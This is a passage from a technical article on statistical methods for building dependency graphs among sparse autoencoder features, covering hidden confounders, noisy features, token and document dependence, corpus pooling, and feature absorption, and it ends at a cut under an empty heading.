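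Wainwright (2012), in *Discussion*, makes the same point with a matrix $zz^\top$ whose vector $z$ is mostly zeros. This matrix is both sparse and low-rank, so it can be assigned to either the sparse or the low-rank part. He suggests accepting this ambiguity when the matrix is small in magnitude, since the resulting error should also be small. For SAE features the ambiguity may often be large. A missing feature for, say, a legal phrase probably has a handful of children rather than hundreds, and those children would appear as an interpretable module.

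The choice of $\gamma$ therefore determines how large a group must be before it counts as the effect of a hidden cause. Chandrasekaran and colleagues advise solving the problem for several values and looking for a range where the edges and the rank stay the same. In the example, an edge group that remains from $\gamma=0.05$ to $\gamma=0.3$ could come from a hidden cause with five children or fewer, but not from one with 25.

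Accounting for hidden variables also reduces precision. The guarantee requires a sample size $n$ proportional to the number of features $p$, while the graphical lasso without hidden variables requires one proportional to $\log p$. Wainwright calls the stronger requirement quite restrictive and asks whether a sharper analysis could improve it. The weakest edge the theorem covers scales as $\sqrt{p/n}$ instead of $\sqrt{\log p/n}$. With 16,384 features and a million independent tokens, these are 0.13 and 0.003, ignoring constants. With 256 features, the first figure falls to 0.016, so the method is more realistic for a selected group of features than for a whole dictionary.

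*Efficient Differentiable Causal Discovery via Reliable Super-Structure Learning* uses the same decomposition to narrow the search for a causal graph. With hidden confounders in the data, it improved accuracy over an earlier method by 3.1 percent and cut the running time by 77 percent. The ordinary graphical lasso failed outright on 25 of the paper's 33 test cases because the covariance matrices were nearly singular, a problem that near-duplicate features would also cause.

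### Removing broad variation first

A simpler approach is to subtract the leading *principal components*, the directions in which the data vary most, from the covariance matrix and estimate a sparse graph from what remains. A hidden cause adds variation that many features share, and this variation tends to dominate those components.

In the example with $m$ children, the first principal component is their average. Subtracting it makes the remainders sum to zero on every token, which leaves each pair with a correlation of $-1/(m-1)$. For 100 children that is about $-0.01$, which a penalty easily removes. For three children it is $-0.5$, so the correction replaces three spurious edges of positive sign with three of negative sign. The zero sum also makes the covariance matrix singular, as a fixed number of active features does in a TopK SAE.

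Wang, Franks and Oh (2021), in *Learning Gaussian Graphical Models with Latent Confounders*, compared removing a component with the sparse-plus-low-rank estimator in simulations with 100 variables. When the hidden cause was strong and acted along a direction in which the true graph produced little variation, removing a component worked best. When it instead acted along the direction of greatest true variation, the sparse-plus-low-rank estimator did better, because removing the component also removed much of the graph. When the hidden cause was weak, the plain graphical lasso did as well as either method.

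They also combined the methods, subtracting a few components and using the low-rank part to model the rest of the hidden variation. In a simulation designed to suit the combination, with six hidden variables, the combination's accuracy score was 1.08 times the score from only removing three components and 2.46 times the score from only removing all six. The last three components carried a large part of the real structure. *RSVP-graphs* (2018) warns that removing too many or too few components can give a poor estimate, and that the leading components of a sample can be far from the true ones.

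Ćevid, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2018), in *Spectral Deconfounding via Perturbed Sparse Linear Models*, avoid choosing a number of components. They consider one target at a time, with predictors $X$, a sparse vector of direct effects $\beta$, and hidden variables that affect both target and predictors. Omitting the hidden variables changes the regression to

$$Y = X(\beta + b) + \varepsilon, \qquad b = \operatorname{Cov}(X)^{-1}\operatorname{Cov}(X,H)\,\delta$$

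where $\delta$ is the effect of the hidden variables on the target. If they affect many predictors, $b$ has many small entries. Their *trim transform* lowers every singular value of $X$ above the median to the median, applies the same transformation to $Y$, and then runs the lasso. Singular values measure how much the data vary along each principal direction, so this shrinks the broad directions without deleting them. Removing principal components is the special case that shrinks a few directions to zero.

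Suppose the target is one of the 100 children. Before the transform, its covariance with every sibling is 1, so the lasso excludes the siblings only if the penalty is at least 1. The 99 predictors vary ten times as much along their average as in any other direction. Trimming removes this excess, which lowers the covariance with each sibling to 0.01. If the target also has a direct link to one sibling, with coefficient 0.3, the transformed covariance with that sibling is 0.31. With a penalty of 0.02, the lasso now finds only the direct link.

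With three children, the false coefficients are 1/3 and no transformation of this type can separate them from real edges. Ćevid and colleagues therefore assume that the hidden variables act on many predictors, and prove that the total error of the estimated coefficients then shrinks as fast as it would without confounding. Recovering the right set of edges still requires a condition like incoherence.

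Later work extends spectral deconfounding to non-linear relations, which matter for SAE codes. *Spectral Deconfounding for High-Dimensional Sparse Additive Models* (2023) gives each predictor its own non-linear effect, and *Spectrally Deconfounded Random Forests* (2025) applies the trim transform to the squared error that a random forest minimises.

### Evidence from gene networks

Biologists have tested these corrections on real data, because laboratory conditions and tissue quality affect thousands of genes at once. In *Addressing confounding artifacts in reconstruction of gene co-expression networks*, Parsana, Ruberman and colleagues (2019) built graphs over 5,000 genes in each of eight human tissues, with 304 to 430 samples per tissue. They counted an edge as correct if the two genes shared a biological pathway. Graphical lasso networks had fewer false discoveries after removing principal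 components than after adjusting for measured technical variables or making no correction, though the gain in lung tissue was moderate. The corrected networks were also much sparser and missed as many true pairs as before.

Cote, Young and Huckins (2022) reported less favourable results in *Comparison of confound adjustment methods in the construction of gene co-expression networks*. They compared five corrections with unadjusted data in seven datasets and scored true and false pairs together. No correction clearly beat the unadjusted data, and removing principal components scored lower than no correction. Removing them reduced false discoveries in two of the three tissues that overlapped with the earlier study, but raised the share of true relations that the network missed.

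The disagreement comes largely from the scoring. A network that keeps only its strongest edges can have few false discoveries but miss most of the structure. Neither scoring system fits a conditional-dependence graph well, since two genes can share a pathway without a direct link, and a method that correctly removes indirect edges would score lower for doing so. Cote and colleagues also used plain correlations to draw their edges. Their results are a reason for caution about removing components, but they are weaker evidence about how partial correlations would respond.

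Subtracting the leading components can overcorrect SAE data, because broad groups of features such as Li and colleagues' lobe for code and mathematics are likely to dominate those components. The subtraction makes sense if topic is a nuisance, but if the analyst wants to study the lobes, it removes them from the data. Parsana and colleagues give a similar warning for densely connected groups of genes.

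### Conditioning on variables the analyst can record

An interpretability researcher has an advantage over a biologist because the researcher knows the token, its position and its source document exactly. In *A Projection-based Conditional Dependence Measure with Applications to High-dimensional Undirected Graphical Models*, Fan, Feng and Xia (2015) regress each node on outside variables like these and then test whether the residuals are independent. In their stock example, the nodes are companies and the outside variables are three market-wide factors. Regressing on the other nodes instead gives the usual conditional-dependence graph, and an analyst can include both.

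Regressing out token identity amounts to subtracting each feature's average for the current token. Position is easier to handle; Engels and colleagues dropped the first 200 tokens of every passage because early tokens are easier for SAEs to reconstruct.

Fan and colleagues test for edges with *distance covariance*, which detects any form of dependence, and assume that the remainders are independent of the outside variables. Sparse codes can violate this assumption, and the test can then report false edges. Suppose A and C can fire only on one particular word, and each does so independently half the time. After subtraction, both remainders are 0 on all other words and either $-0.5$ or $0.5$ on this one. They are uncorrelated, but one is non-zero exactly when the other is, so distance covariance gives an edge between two features that are independent given the word. Partial correlation gives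 no edge here, and neither does a test carried out separately within each word.

Conditioning on token identity also changes which graph is being estimated. A feature that fires on every occurrence of one word, and nowhere else, is constant once the word is known, so it loses all its edges. This is appropriate if the graph should show what the model adds to its input, but not if it should include word-level features.

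| Method | What the analyst supplies | Best suited to | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded covariates | the variables themselves | position, token identity | unrecorded causes remain |
| Sparse plus low rank | two penalties | hidden causes with many children | small groups of children become edges, and dense groups of edges become hidden causes |
| Removing principal components | the number of components | hidden causes that dominate the variance | deletes broad structure that belongs to the graph |
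| Trim transform | the lasso penalty | hidden causes with many children | causes with few children remain |

Correcting for the recorded covariates is the natural first step because they are easy to use and their meaning is clear. Comparing the graph before and after one of the other corrections then shows which edges depend on broad shared variation.

### A noisy feature is a partly omitted one

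A variable can have a column and still fail to do its job, if the column measures it badly. Take the earlier chain A–B–C with correlations of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.64, and suppose the table contains only B*, a noisy version of B. Its *reliability* $\kappa$ is the squared correlation between B* and B, and the noise is unrelated to A and C. The correlation of B* with either end is then $0.8\sqrt\kappa$, and the partial correlation of the ends is

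$$\rho_{AC\cdot B^*} = \frac{0.64 - 0.64\,\kappa}{1-0.64\,\kappa}$$

| Reliability of B* | False edge A–C | True edges A–B* and B*–C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.62 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 0.64 | 0 |

Measuring B with a reliability of zero is the same as omitting it. At a reliability of 0.5, the false edge between A and C is already stronger than the true edges, so any cutoff that removes it also removes them. Noise in A or C does less harm because it weakens the true edges but leaves the partial correlation between A and C given B at zero.

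An SAE's codes are deterministic, so noise here means a mismatch between a feature and the concept it stands for. For a rare concept, the reliability of an on/off feature is approximately its precision times its recall. Precision is the share of the feature's firings on which the concept is present, and recall is the share of the concept's tokens on which the feature fires. A feature that never fires wrongly but misses half of its concept's tokens has a reliability of about 0.5. If the misses occur at random, the table above applies directly to this feature. JumpReLU thresholds cause misses whenever a concept is only weakly present. Uniform shrinkage is harmless because multiplying every strength by 0.9 doesn't change any correlations.

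If the analyst knows the reliability $\kappa$, dividing the measured correlations of B* by $\sqrt\kappa$ restores the original values and removes the false edge. The difficulty is estimating $\kappa$. Matching features from two separately trained SAEs are two measurements of the same concept, and their correlation would equal $\kappa$ if they were equally reliable and had independent errors. But SAEs of different sizes tend to fail on the same tokens. These shared errors raise the correlation above $\kappa$, so the analyst overestimates $\kappa$ and corrects too little, which leaves part of the false edge in place.

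Including both measurements as columns helps somewhat. Two versions of B with reliability 0.5 and independent errors reduce the false partial correlation from 0.47 to 0.37, and five would reduce it to 0.23. This is a reason not to discard near-duplicate features before estimation, even though keeping them makes individual edges harder to assign.

### What screening removes

Screening deliberately omits variables, such as every feature that fires on less than 1 percent of tokens. A single rare feature can explain only a limited correlation between the features that remain. If an omitted feature B fires on 0.1 percent of tokens and a retained feature A fires on 1 percent, their correlation cannot exceed about 0.31. The same limit applies to B and a second retained feature C that also fires on 1 percent, so B can account for a correlation of at most 0.1 between A and C. Many rare features together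 can account for much more. If A and C both fire exactly when any of ten such features does, and those ten never coincide, A and C are perfectly correlated, and the features responsible are missing from the analysis.

Screening pairs by correlation, as the pilot analysis of Gemma Scope did, can remove a noisy mediator. In an exact chain with a single mediator, B passes any cutoff that C passes, because B correlates with A at least as strongly as C does. This is no longer guaranteed when B is measured with noise. In the example above with reliability 0.5, the correlation with A is 0.57 for B* and 0.64 for C. A cutoff of 0.6 therefore keeps C and drops B*, which raises the false partial correlation from 0.47 to 0.64.

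Screening can also produce a false edge when many weak mediators link two features. Suppose A influences 100 features, each of which correlates with it at 0.2 and has its own independent noise, and C correlates at 0.9 with their average. Then A and C correlate at 0.81, although they are independent given the 100 mediators. Each mediator correlates with C at only 0.2, so screening at 0.3 drops all of them and keeps A–C, which becomes the strongest edge in the neighbourhood. The nodewise regressions for A and C both select this edge, so the AND rule does not remove it.

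Correlation screening misses edges when two influences cancel. In the earlier case where A and C were uncorrelated but each had a correlation of 0.6 with B, the partial correlation between A and C given B was $-0.56$. A correlation screen discards that pair before any regression can find the edge. Among SAE features, this is likely to happen to pairs that share a context but exclude each other within it, because their overall correlation can be close to zero.

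A second pass can recover some of these losses. After fitting the regression for A, the analyst correlates its prediction errors with each feature that the screen excluded, adds the most strongly correlated ones, and fits again. In the example with cancellation, the errors from regressing A on B have a correlation of $-0.45$ with C, so the second pass adds C. The 100 weak mediators are harder to recover because, once C is in the regression, each has a correlation of about 0.06 with the errors, less than the 0.2 that failed to pass the first screen. Recovering them requires a much lower cutoff or no screen at all, which is feasible for a few hundred features and a million tokens.

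## Tokens, documents and corpora pooled as one sample

Omitted features and failed screens affect the columns of the table of codes. There is also a problem with the rows, because the estimators treat every token as an independent draw from one distribution. They do not use the order of the tokens, the document each token came from, or the source of that document, so shuffling the rows would not change the graph.

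SAE training makes the same assumption. Its objective adds up a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty for each token. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Priors in Time* that this sum corresponds to a probability model in which codes are independent and identically distributed over tokens. The activations they measured in two language models do not fit this model. The activations occupy more dimensions later in the text, and the correlation between activations a fixed distance apart also changes with position. The preceding 500 tokens account for up to 80 percent of the variance of the current activation. Common training software also shuffles the activations. The preprint *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) describes disabling this step to study their sequence.

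Individual features persist too, some far longer than others. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) projected the activation vector onto each feature's decoder direction and measured how much of the rise in this signal remained at later tokens after the feature fired. The signal faded more slowly in natural documents than in sequences assembled from sentences of different documents, so part of the persistence comes from the document as a whole. The signal can stay raised while below the firing threshold, so the codes may persist less than the signal.

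### How much a document is worth

Suppose $n$ tokens come from documents of $m$ tokens each, and a feature's values on any two tokens of the same document have correlation $\rho$. Each document then contributes $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances to the variance of the total, and the sample mean is as precise as one from

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent tokens. With a million tokens in 1,000-token documents and an illustrative $\rho$ of 0.05, the denominator is 50.95 and the effective sample size is about 19,600. Longer documents hardly help, because a document can never be worth more than $1/\rho = 20$ independent tokens.

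Edges depend on correlations between features, for which the loss is smaller. If A and B are independent of each other, the product of their standardised values has a within-document correlation of $\rho_A\rho_B$, so the formula becomes

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho_A\rho_B}$$

| Within-document correlation of both features | Effective tokens for a mean | Effective tokens for the correlation of A and B | Factor by which the usual standard error of that correlation is too small |
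|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 19,600 | 286,000 | 1.9 |
| 0.3 | 3,300 | 11,000 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 32 |

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) assumes that high-level features are nearly constant within a sequence. The last row is the limiting case, where a feature is exactly constant within a document, so a document of any length provides only one observation of it. For a partial correlation, the within-document correlations that matter are those of the regression residuals, which are lower if other features account for the document's topic.

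Even with the values in the second row, a test of a mean at the 5 percent level would reject a true hypothesis 78 percent of the time, and a test for correlation between two independent features would do so 29 percent of the time. The cutoff of 6.3 standard errors, which was meant to keep the chance of any false edge among 134 million pairs below 5 percent, is effectively a cutoff of 3.4. If all the features were independent, about 100,000 pairs would pass it.

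Rare features are even more troublesome because they fire in bursts, which can look like either attraction or exclusion between features. Suppose there are 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens, and feature A fires on a tenth of the tokens in ten of them and nowhere else. Feature B does the same in ten documents chosen independently. Each feature fires on 0.1 percent of all tokens and has a within-document correlation of only 0.1. If tokens were independent, the pair would co-fire once on average, and the probability of ten or more co-firings would be about one in nine million. But about one such pair in ten shares a document, and a shared document produces ten co-firings on average. The other pairs never co-fire, although independent tokens would give a count of zero only 37 percent of the time.

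### Resampling whole documents

Resampling individual tokens does not reveal this problem. If A and B share one document with ten co-firings, a random half of the tokens will contain about five of them, and the false edge will recur in nearly every run. If the analyst draws random halves of the documents, the shared document is missing from half of the runs, so the edge cannot reach a stability threshold of 0.9. Cross-validation should also hold out whole documents, because otherwise test and training tokens come from the same documents. Near-identical pages from one website should stay together for the same reason.

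Shuffling each column token by token to create null data, as the pilot analysis of Gemma Scope did, breaks up the bursts and so understates how often unrelated features co-fire. A better null pairs feature A's intact sequence from one document with feature B's from another, which preserves each feature's bursts but removes any relation between the two features.

Analysts can also reduce the dependence by collecting fewer tokens from each of more documents. For estimating a mean, ten randomly placed tokens from each of 100,000 documents are equivalent to about 690,000 independent tokens, compared with 19,600 for 1,000 complete documents. This takes more computing time, since the model must still process the text before each sampled token.

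### Separate graphs for features and positions

Another approach is to model the dependence between tokens. A passage becomes a matrix $X$ with one row per feature and one column per position. With 256 features and 1,000 positions, an unrestricted covariance matrix for all the entries would have about 33 billion parameters. *Kronecker* models reduce this to about half a million by giving features and positions a matrix each:

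$$\operatorname{Cov}(X_{as},\,X_{bt}) = U_{ab}\,V_{st}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are features, $s$ and $t$ are positions, and the zeros of $U^{-1}$ and $V^{-1}$ give two separate graphs.

In *Graph Estimation Based on Neighborhood Selection for Matrix-variate Data*, Shin, Lim and Park (2025) estimate both graphs with the nodewise lasso. For the feature graph, they pool all positions of all matrices as if they were independent. Under the Kronecker model, pooling still targets the right graph, because $V$ multiplies every covariance between features by the same number, and that number cancels out of the regression coefficients. Pooling dependent positions does change the amount of noise, and the penalty in their theorem grows with the square root of the largest eigenvalue of $V$. For a constant within-document correlation of 0.05, that eigenvalue is 50.95, the same factor as before, so the theorem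 requires a penalty about seven times as large as for independent tokens. This penalty is cautious, since the sampling error of a correlation between independent features grows only 1.9-fold.

The theorem assumes Gaussian data, incoherence, and eigenvalues that stay bounded as passages get longer. A constant within-document correlation violates the eigenvalue bound, because the largest eigenvalue then grows in proportion to length. The theorem also requires the number of matrices to grow with the logarithm of the number of features, so it gives no guarantee for a few very long documents. In simulations with only 20 matrices of 20 to 50 rows and columns, the method recovered edges better than two earlier methods in every setting.

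For SAE features, the least plausible assumption is that all features share the same $V$. This requires a feature for commas to persist as long as one for legal writing, but Luo and colleagues found a wide range of persistence times. The model is also symmetric in time, so feature A followed by feature B must have the same covariance as B followed by A. It gives each position its own row in $V$, which suits recordings timed from a stimulus better than documents, because the 57th token means something different in each document.

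*Graphical Modelling without Independence Assumptions for Uncentered Data* (2024) uses a *Kronecker sum* instead, and builds the precision matrix from a feature part $\Omega$ and a position part $\Gamma$:

$$\Omega\oplus\Gamma = \Omega\otimes I + I\otimes\Gamma$$

Each entry is then linked only to other features at the same position and to the same feature at other positions. With two joined features and two joined positions, the sum model joins four of the six pairs of entries, while the product model joins all six. *DNNLasso* (2024) fits the sum model with lasso penalties on both parts. Computation is manageable because every eigenvalue of the large matrix is an eigenvalue of $\Omega$ plus one of $\Gamma$.

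If the Kronecker sum is the right model, pooling tokens no longer estimates the feature graph. The pooled covariance matrix is then an average of the inverses $(\Omega+\gamma_k I)^{-1}$, one for each eigenvalue $\gamma_k$ of $\Gamma$. The inverse of that average generally does not have zeros where $\Omega$ does. Whether pooling only makes the estimate less precise or also creates false edges therefore depends on the form of the dependence between tokens.

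### Same-token and lagged edges

A time-series graph keeps the direction of the text. Let P be a feature with variance 1 that varies independently from token to token, and let A and C each equal 0.6 times P's value on the previous token, plus independent noise that brings their variance to 1. On any one token, A and C have a correlation of 0.36. Their common cause is P's value in the previous row. P's current value is independent of both, so controlling for it leaves their partial correlation at 0.36, and the pooled graph joins them. Adding P's previous value as a predictor reduces the partial correlation to zero and gives two lagged edges, from P to A and from P to C.

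The general linear model is

$$z_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{L}B_\tau\,z_{t-\tau} + M z_t + \varepsilon_t$$

where $z_t$ holds the features on token $t$, the matrices $B_\tau$ hold the lagged effects, $M$ holds the same-token effects and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise. An analyst who wants undirected same-token edges can regress every feature on the earlier tokens and then estimate a conditional-dependence graph from the residuals. With 256 features and 20 lags, each regression has 5,120 lagged predictors. With 16,384 features, the lagged matrices hold more than five billion coefficients, and 20 tokens is still a short window for a model whose attention can reach back thousands.

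Song, Sun and colleagues, in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, learn the features and these relations together. They assume that activations are a linear mixture $x_t = Az_t$, and they train on the reconstruction error plus penalties on the absolute values of the noise and of the entries of $B_\tau$ and $M$. Their main theorem has four groups of assumptions:

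- The noise is independent across tokens and across concepts.
- There are at most as many concepts as activation dimensions, $A$ has full column rank, and the matrix for the longest lag is invertible.
- The process is stable, so effects die out over time.
- At most one noise component is Gaussian.

Even then, the data determine the concepts only up to an invertible mixture. Recovering individual concepts also requires sparse estimation and a further condition on $M$. One such condition is that every concept with same-token effects influences at least one concept that no other concept influences. The preprint relied on a different theorem, but according to the conference version, one of that theorem's key assumptions cannot hold in a linear model.

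The main experiment in the preprint used 50 million training tokens and 3,072 features on Pythia-160M. The model's activations have 768 dimensions, so $A$ could not have full column rank, but according to a footnote, sparsity can make up for this. In legal text that begins with "APPEALS" and ends with "AFFIRMED", the coefficient linking the two concepts was 19.95 times the standard deviation of all the coefficients. A lagged regression on ordinary SAE codes scored 0.54 on the same measure. The two methods scored 8.63 and 0.94 for XML files, and 2.66 and 0.74 for emails.

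This comparison favours the new method by an unknown amount, because a penalty that pushes most coefficients towards zero also shrinks the standard deviation in the denominator, and the baseline regression is described without one. The relations themselves are plausible, though many follow fixed formats, such as citations and code. The linear form lets the method scale to more dimensions. In synthetic tests it handled 1,024, while one non-linear competitor ran out of memory above 200 and another could not go beyond 16. The arrows in $M$ are harder to justify, because an encoder computes all the features of a token in one step.

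Another option is to change the features themselves. In Luo and colleagues' Persistent SAE, each feature has a state, which is a weighted average of its previous state and its activation on the current token. The SAE learns a separate weight for each feature, and a higher weight on the previous state means a longer memory. Most features ended up with a short memory and a few with a long one. An analyst could use the previous token's states as predictors, which would add 256 columns for 256 features instead of 5,120. The states summarise the past much more coarsely than separate lags do, so they would remove only some of the lagged confounding.

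Lubana and colleagues split each activation into a part that earlier tokens predict and a new part, and assume that only the new part is uncorrelated over time. Estimating a graph from features of the new part would make the rows of data closer to independent, but the graph would omit relations among the slow features that describe a document's subject.

### Edges created by mixing sources

Dependence between rows mostly makes estimates less precise. Differences between sources can create edges outright. Suppose A and B are independent in each of two corpora, and both fire on 1 percent of tokens in the first and 10 percent in the second. Pooled in equal amounts, each fires on 5.5 percent of tokens, so chance predicts co-firing on $0.055^2 = 0.30$ percent. The actual rate is

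$$\tfrac12\,(0.01^2 + 0.10^2) = 0.505\ \text{percent}$$

or 1.67 times as much. The correlation is 0.039, which is 39 standard errors from zero with a million independent tokens, and the Ising coupling is 0.59. If A instead prefers the first corpus and B the second, with the same two rates, they co-fire only a third as often as chance predicts, and the pooled data suggest that they exclude each other.

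Both cases follow from splitting the pooled covariance into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(A,B) = \underbrace{\mathbb E\big[\operatorname{Cov}(A,B\mid\text{source})\big]}_{\text{within sources}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Cov}\big(\mathbb E[A\mid\text{source}],\,\mathbb E[B\mid\text{source}]\big)}_{\text{between sources}}$$

The same identity applies when each document is treated as a source. If the firing rates of A and B vary independently of each other across documents, the second term is zero and pooling only reduces the effective sample size. If the rates vary together, pooling also produces an edge between A and B, and conditioning on other features removes that edge only to the extent that those features identify the source.

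For a linear graph, subtracting each feature's mean within its source removes the between-source term exactly. In an Ising regression, the analyst can add the source as an extra predictor, which lets each feature have a different base rate in each corpus. Both corrections are easy if the analyst has kept the source labels. Subtracting document means also removes relations between topics, so it is appropriate only if the graph should describe what happens within a document.

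### Graphs that differ between sources

Even after the means are equalised, pooling can hide an edge if the dependence itself differs between corpora. If A and B have a correlation of 0.3 in computer code and $-0.3$ in prose, with equal means and variances in both, the pooled correlation is zero and the edge disappears. Estimating a separate graph for each corpus avoids this but makes chance differences look real. An edge whose true strength is exactly at the detection cutoff has a probability of one half of appearing in each corpus, so with two corpora it appears in exactly one of them half the time. This could explain some of the edges found in only one of FineWeb and WMDP-bio.

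The *joint graphical lasso*, which Danaher, Wang and Witten proposed in 2014, estimates all the graphs together and penalises differences between them. With $K$ corpora of $n_k$ tokens each, its fused version minimises

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} n_k\Big[\operatorname{tr}(\hat\Sigma_k\Theta_k)-\log\det\Theta_k\Big] + \lambda_1\sum_k\sum_{i\ne j}\big|\Theta_{ij}^{(k)}\big| + \lambda_2\sum_{k<k'}\sum_{i,j}\big|\Theta_{ij}^{(k)}-\Theta_{ij}^{(k')}\big|$$

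The first penalty removes edges, and the second makes many entries exactly equal across corpora. Each $\hat\Sigma_k$ uses its own corpus's means, so differences in firing rates between corpora do not create edges by themselves.

A simplified case with one coefficient per corpus shows what the second penalty does. Suppose the unpenalised estimates are 0.10 and 0.04, and the loss for each is half the squared error. With $\lambda_1=0.05$ alone, the estimates become 0.05 and 0, so the edge seems specific to the first corpus. Adding $\lambda_2=0.03$ pulls both estimates to their average of 0.07, and the first penalty then reduces each to 0.02, so both graphs contain the edge. A larger $\lambda_2$ can also erase real differences between the corpora. The number of corpus-specific edges therefore depends on $\lambda_2$, just as the total number of edges depends on $\lambda_1$.

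When the source is a matter of degree, as with position in a document, the graph can vary continuously. Lin, Zhang and Michailidis (2025), in *Covariate-dependent Graphical Model Estimation via Neural Networks with Statistical Guarantees*, use the regressions

$$x_j = \sum_{k\neq j}\beta_{jk}(w)\,x_k + \varepsilon_j$$

where $w$ holds the recorded covariates and a neural network computes the coefficients $\beta_{jk}(w)$ from them. Earlier methods made the coefficients linear in the covariates, or smoothed over a single covariate. The extra flexibility is expensive in a large dictionary. A single network would have 65,280 outputs for 256 features and 268 million for 16,384. Lin and colleagues prove that thresholding the estimated coefficients recovers edges under certain conditions, but they assume independent samples, so dependence within documents remains a problem.

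The equation also has no intercept. In the two-corpus example, regressing A on B without one gives coefficients of 0.01 and 0.10, even though the features are independent in both corpora. The analyst therefore has to subtract each feature's mean for the given value of $w$ before fitting.

### Larger units of text

Some studies pool tokens into larger units before estimating anything. Winnicki and colleagues, who build graphs from a biology textbook, count a feature as present in a sentence if its strongest activation there exceeds a threshold set for that feature, and as present in a paragraph, subchapter or chapter if it is present in any sentence within it. They then compute Jaccard similarity at each level and keep each feature's strongest neighbours.

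The choice of unit changes the graph greatly. The share of edge weight between features with the same main chapter falls from 0.870 for sentences to 0.230 for chapters. One reason is that nearly every feature fires at least once in a long enough text. The last column of the table gives the similarity, at assumed unit lengths, of two independent features that each fire on 0.1 percent of tokens.

| Unit | Share of edge weight within a chapter, Winnicki and colleagues | Assumed length in tokens | Jaccard similarity of two independent features |
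|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 0.870 | 20 | 0.01 |
| Paragraph | 0.811 | 200 | 0.10 |
| Subchapter | 0.575 | 1,000 | 0.46 |
| Chapter | 0.230 | 10,000 | 1.00 |

Real features cluster by topic, so their chance similarity rises more slowly than this. But a textbook also has few chapters, so the chapter graph has few rows and many features with identical patterns of presence.

An edge can even change sign when the sampling unit changes. Suppose every sentence has 20 tokens, and features A and B each fire once in the same tenth of sentences but never on the same token, as features for "appeals" and "affirmed" might. Each fires on 0.5 percent of tokens, and their correlation is $-0.005$ over tokens but 1 over sentences. Both are correct, since they measure co-occurrence within different units.

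Pooling tokens into paragraphs can also add an edge between the two ends of a chain. Suppose B fires independently on 1 percent of tokens, and A and C each fire on a random half of the tokens where B fires, independently of each other. Over tokens, A and C have a partial correlation of zero given B. Now suppose the data record only whether each feature appears in a 200-token paragraph. B fires twice per paragraph on average, and A and C are both more likely to appear when it fires more often. Conditioning on B's presence doesn't control for how often it fired, so A and C have a partial correlation of 0.15.

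Summing each feature's activations over the paragraph avoids this error when tokens are independent. Every covariance then grows by the same factor of 200, so the partial correlations don't change. When tokens depend on one another, the sums also include covariances between different tokens. Relations between tokens, such as "appeals" and "affirmed", are the reason to use a larger unit.

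## One concept spread over several features

An SAE often splits one concept among several features, and better sampling of the rows does not fix this problem in the columns. These features depend on one another regardless of the text or the unit of pooling, so even a perfect estimator with unlimited data would connect them in the graph.

### Splitting and absorption

*Feature splitting*, in which narrower features replace broad ones as SAEs grow, is the simplest case. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, cites a feature for base64, a code that writes binary data as ordinary characters. Larger SAEs replaced it with separate features for the digits, letters and ASCII characters in such text. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a similar split in a Gemma Scope SAE, with one feature for tokens that start with a lower-case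 l and another for those that start with an upper-case L. They consider such splits mostly harmless, because both features are easy to find. Splits matter more in a dependency graph because no token starts with both letters, so the two features exclude each other and the graph gains an edge between two nodes that could have been one.

*Absorption* is harder to notice. It happens when concepts form a hierarchy, which Chanin and colleagues define as a narrow concept that occurs only where a broad one does. They built synthetic activations from four concepts with perpendicular directions, a broad one present 25 percent of the time and three narrow ones each present 5 percent of the time, and trained an SAE with four features. When the concepts were independent, the SAE learned one feature for each. When one of the narrow concepts could occur only with the broad one, the broad concept's feature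 stopped activating whenever that narrow concept was present, and the narrow concept's feature pointed along the sum of both directions.

The sparsity penalty explains this. Let $p$ and $c$ be the directions of the broad and narrow concepts, each of length 1, so that a token with both has the activation $p+c$. Two separate features represent it with strengths 1 and 1, for a total of 2. A single feature with direction $(p+c)/\sqrt2$ needs a strength of $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. Both options reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the single feature incurs a smaller penalty, whether the penalty applies to total strength or to the number of active features.

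The same thing happens in language models. In one layer-3 Gemma Scope SAE, a feature fires on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", where a feature for that word fires instead. The "short" feature's component along the "starts with S" direction is only about a fifth as large as the main feature's, but the "short" feature fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of that direction. When Chanin and colleagues set the "short" feature to zero, the model's score for the correct first letter fell far more than when they did the same to any other feature. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" feature, setting it to zero had no significant effect. They found absorption in all of the hundreds of SAEs they tested.

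### An implication that appears as an exclusion

Suppose a broad concept is present on 25 percent of tokens and a narrow one on 5 percent, always together with the broad one. A third concept is present on 60 percent of tokens with the broad concept and 10 percent of tokens without it, whether or not the narrow concept is present. The graph of these concepts is a chain with the broad concept in the middle.

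After absorption, the broad feature fires only on the 20 percent of tokens where the broad concept appears without the narrow one. Its correlation with the narrow feature falls from 0.40 to $-0.11$. The partial correlations below are for features recorded as on or off.

| Pair | One feature per concept | After absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Broad and narrow | 0.35 | −0.24 |
| Broad and third | 0.49 | 0.49 |
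| Narrow and third | 0 | 0.29 |

The edge between the broad and narrow features has changed sign, so the two concepts appear to exclude each other when one actually implies the other. A false edge has also appeared between the narrow and third features. When the broad feature is inactive, the broad concept may still be present, and the narrow feature's activity is then the only evidence of it in the table.

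An analyst who knows which pair is involved can restore all the values in the first column by marking the broad feature as active wherever the narrow one fires. Finding the pairs is harder. Two features that never fire together but have positively aligned decoder directions are candidates, though the alignment can be weak. The "short" feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction for "starts with S".

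### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

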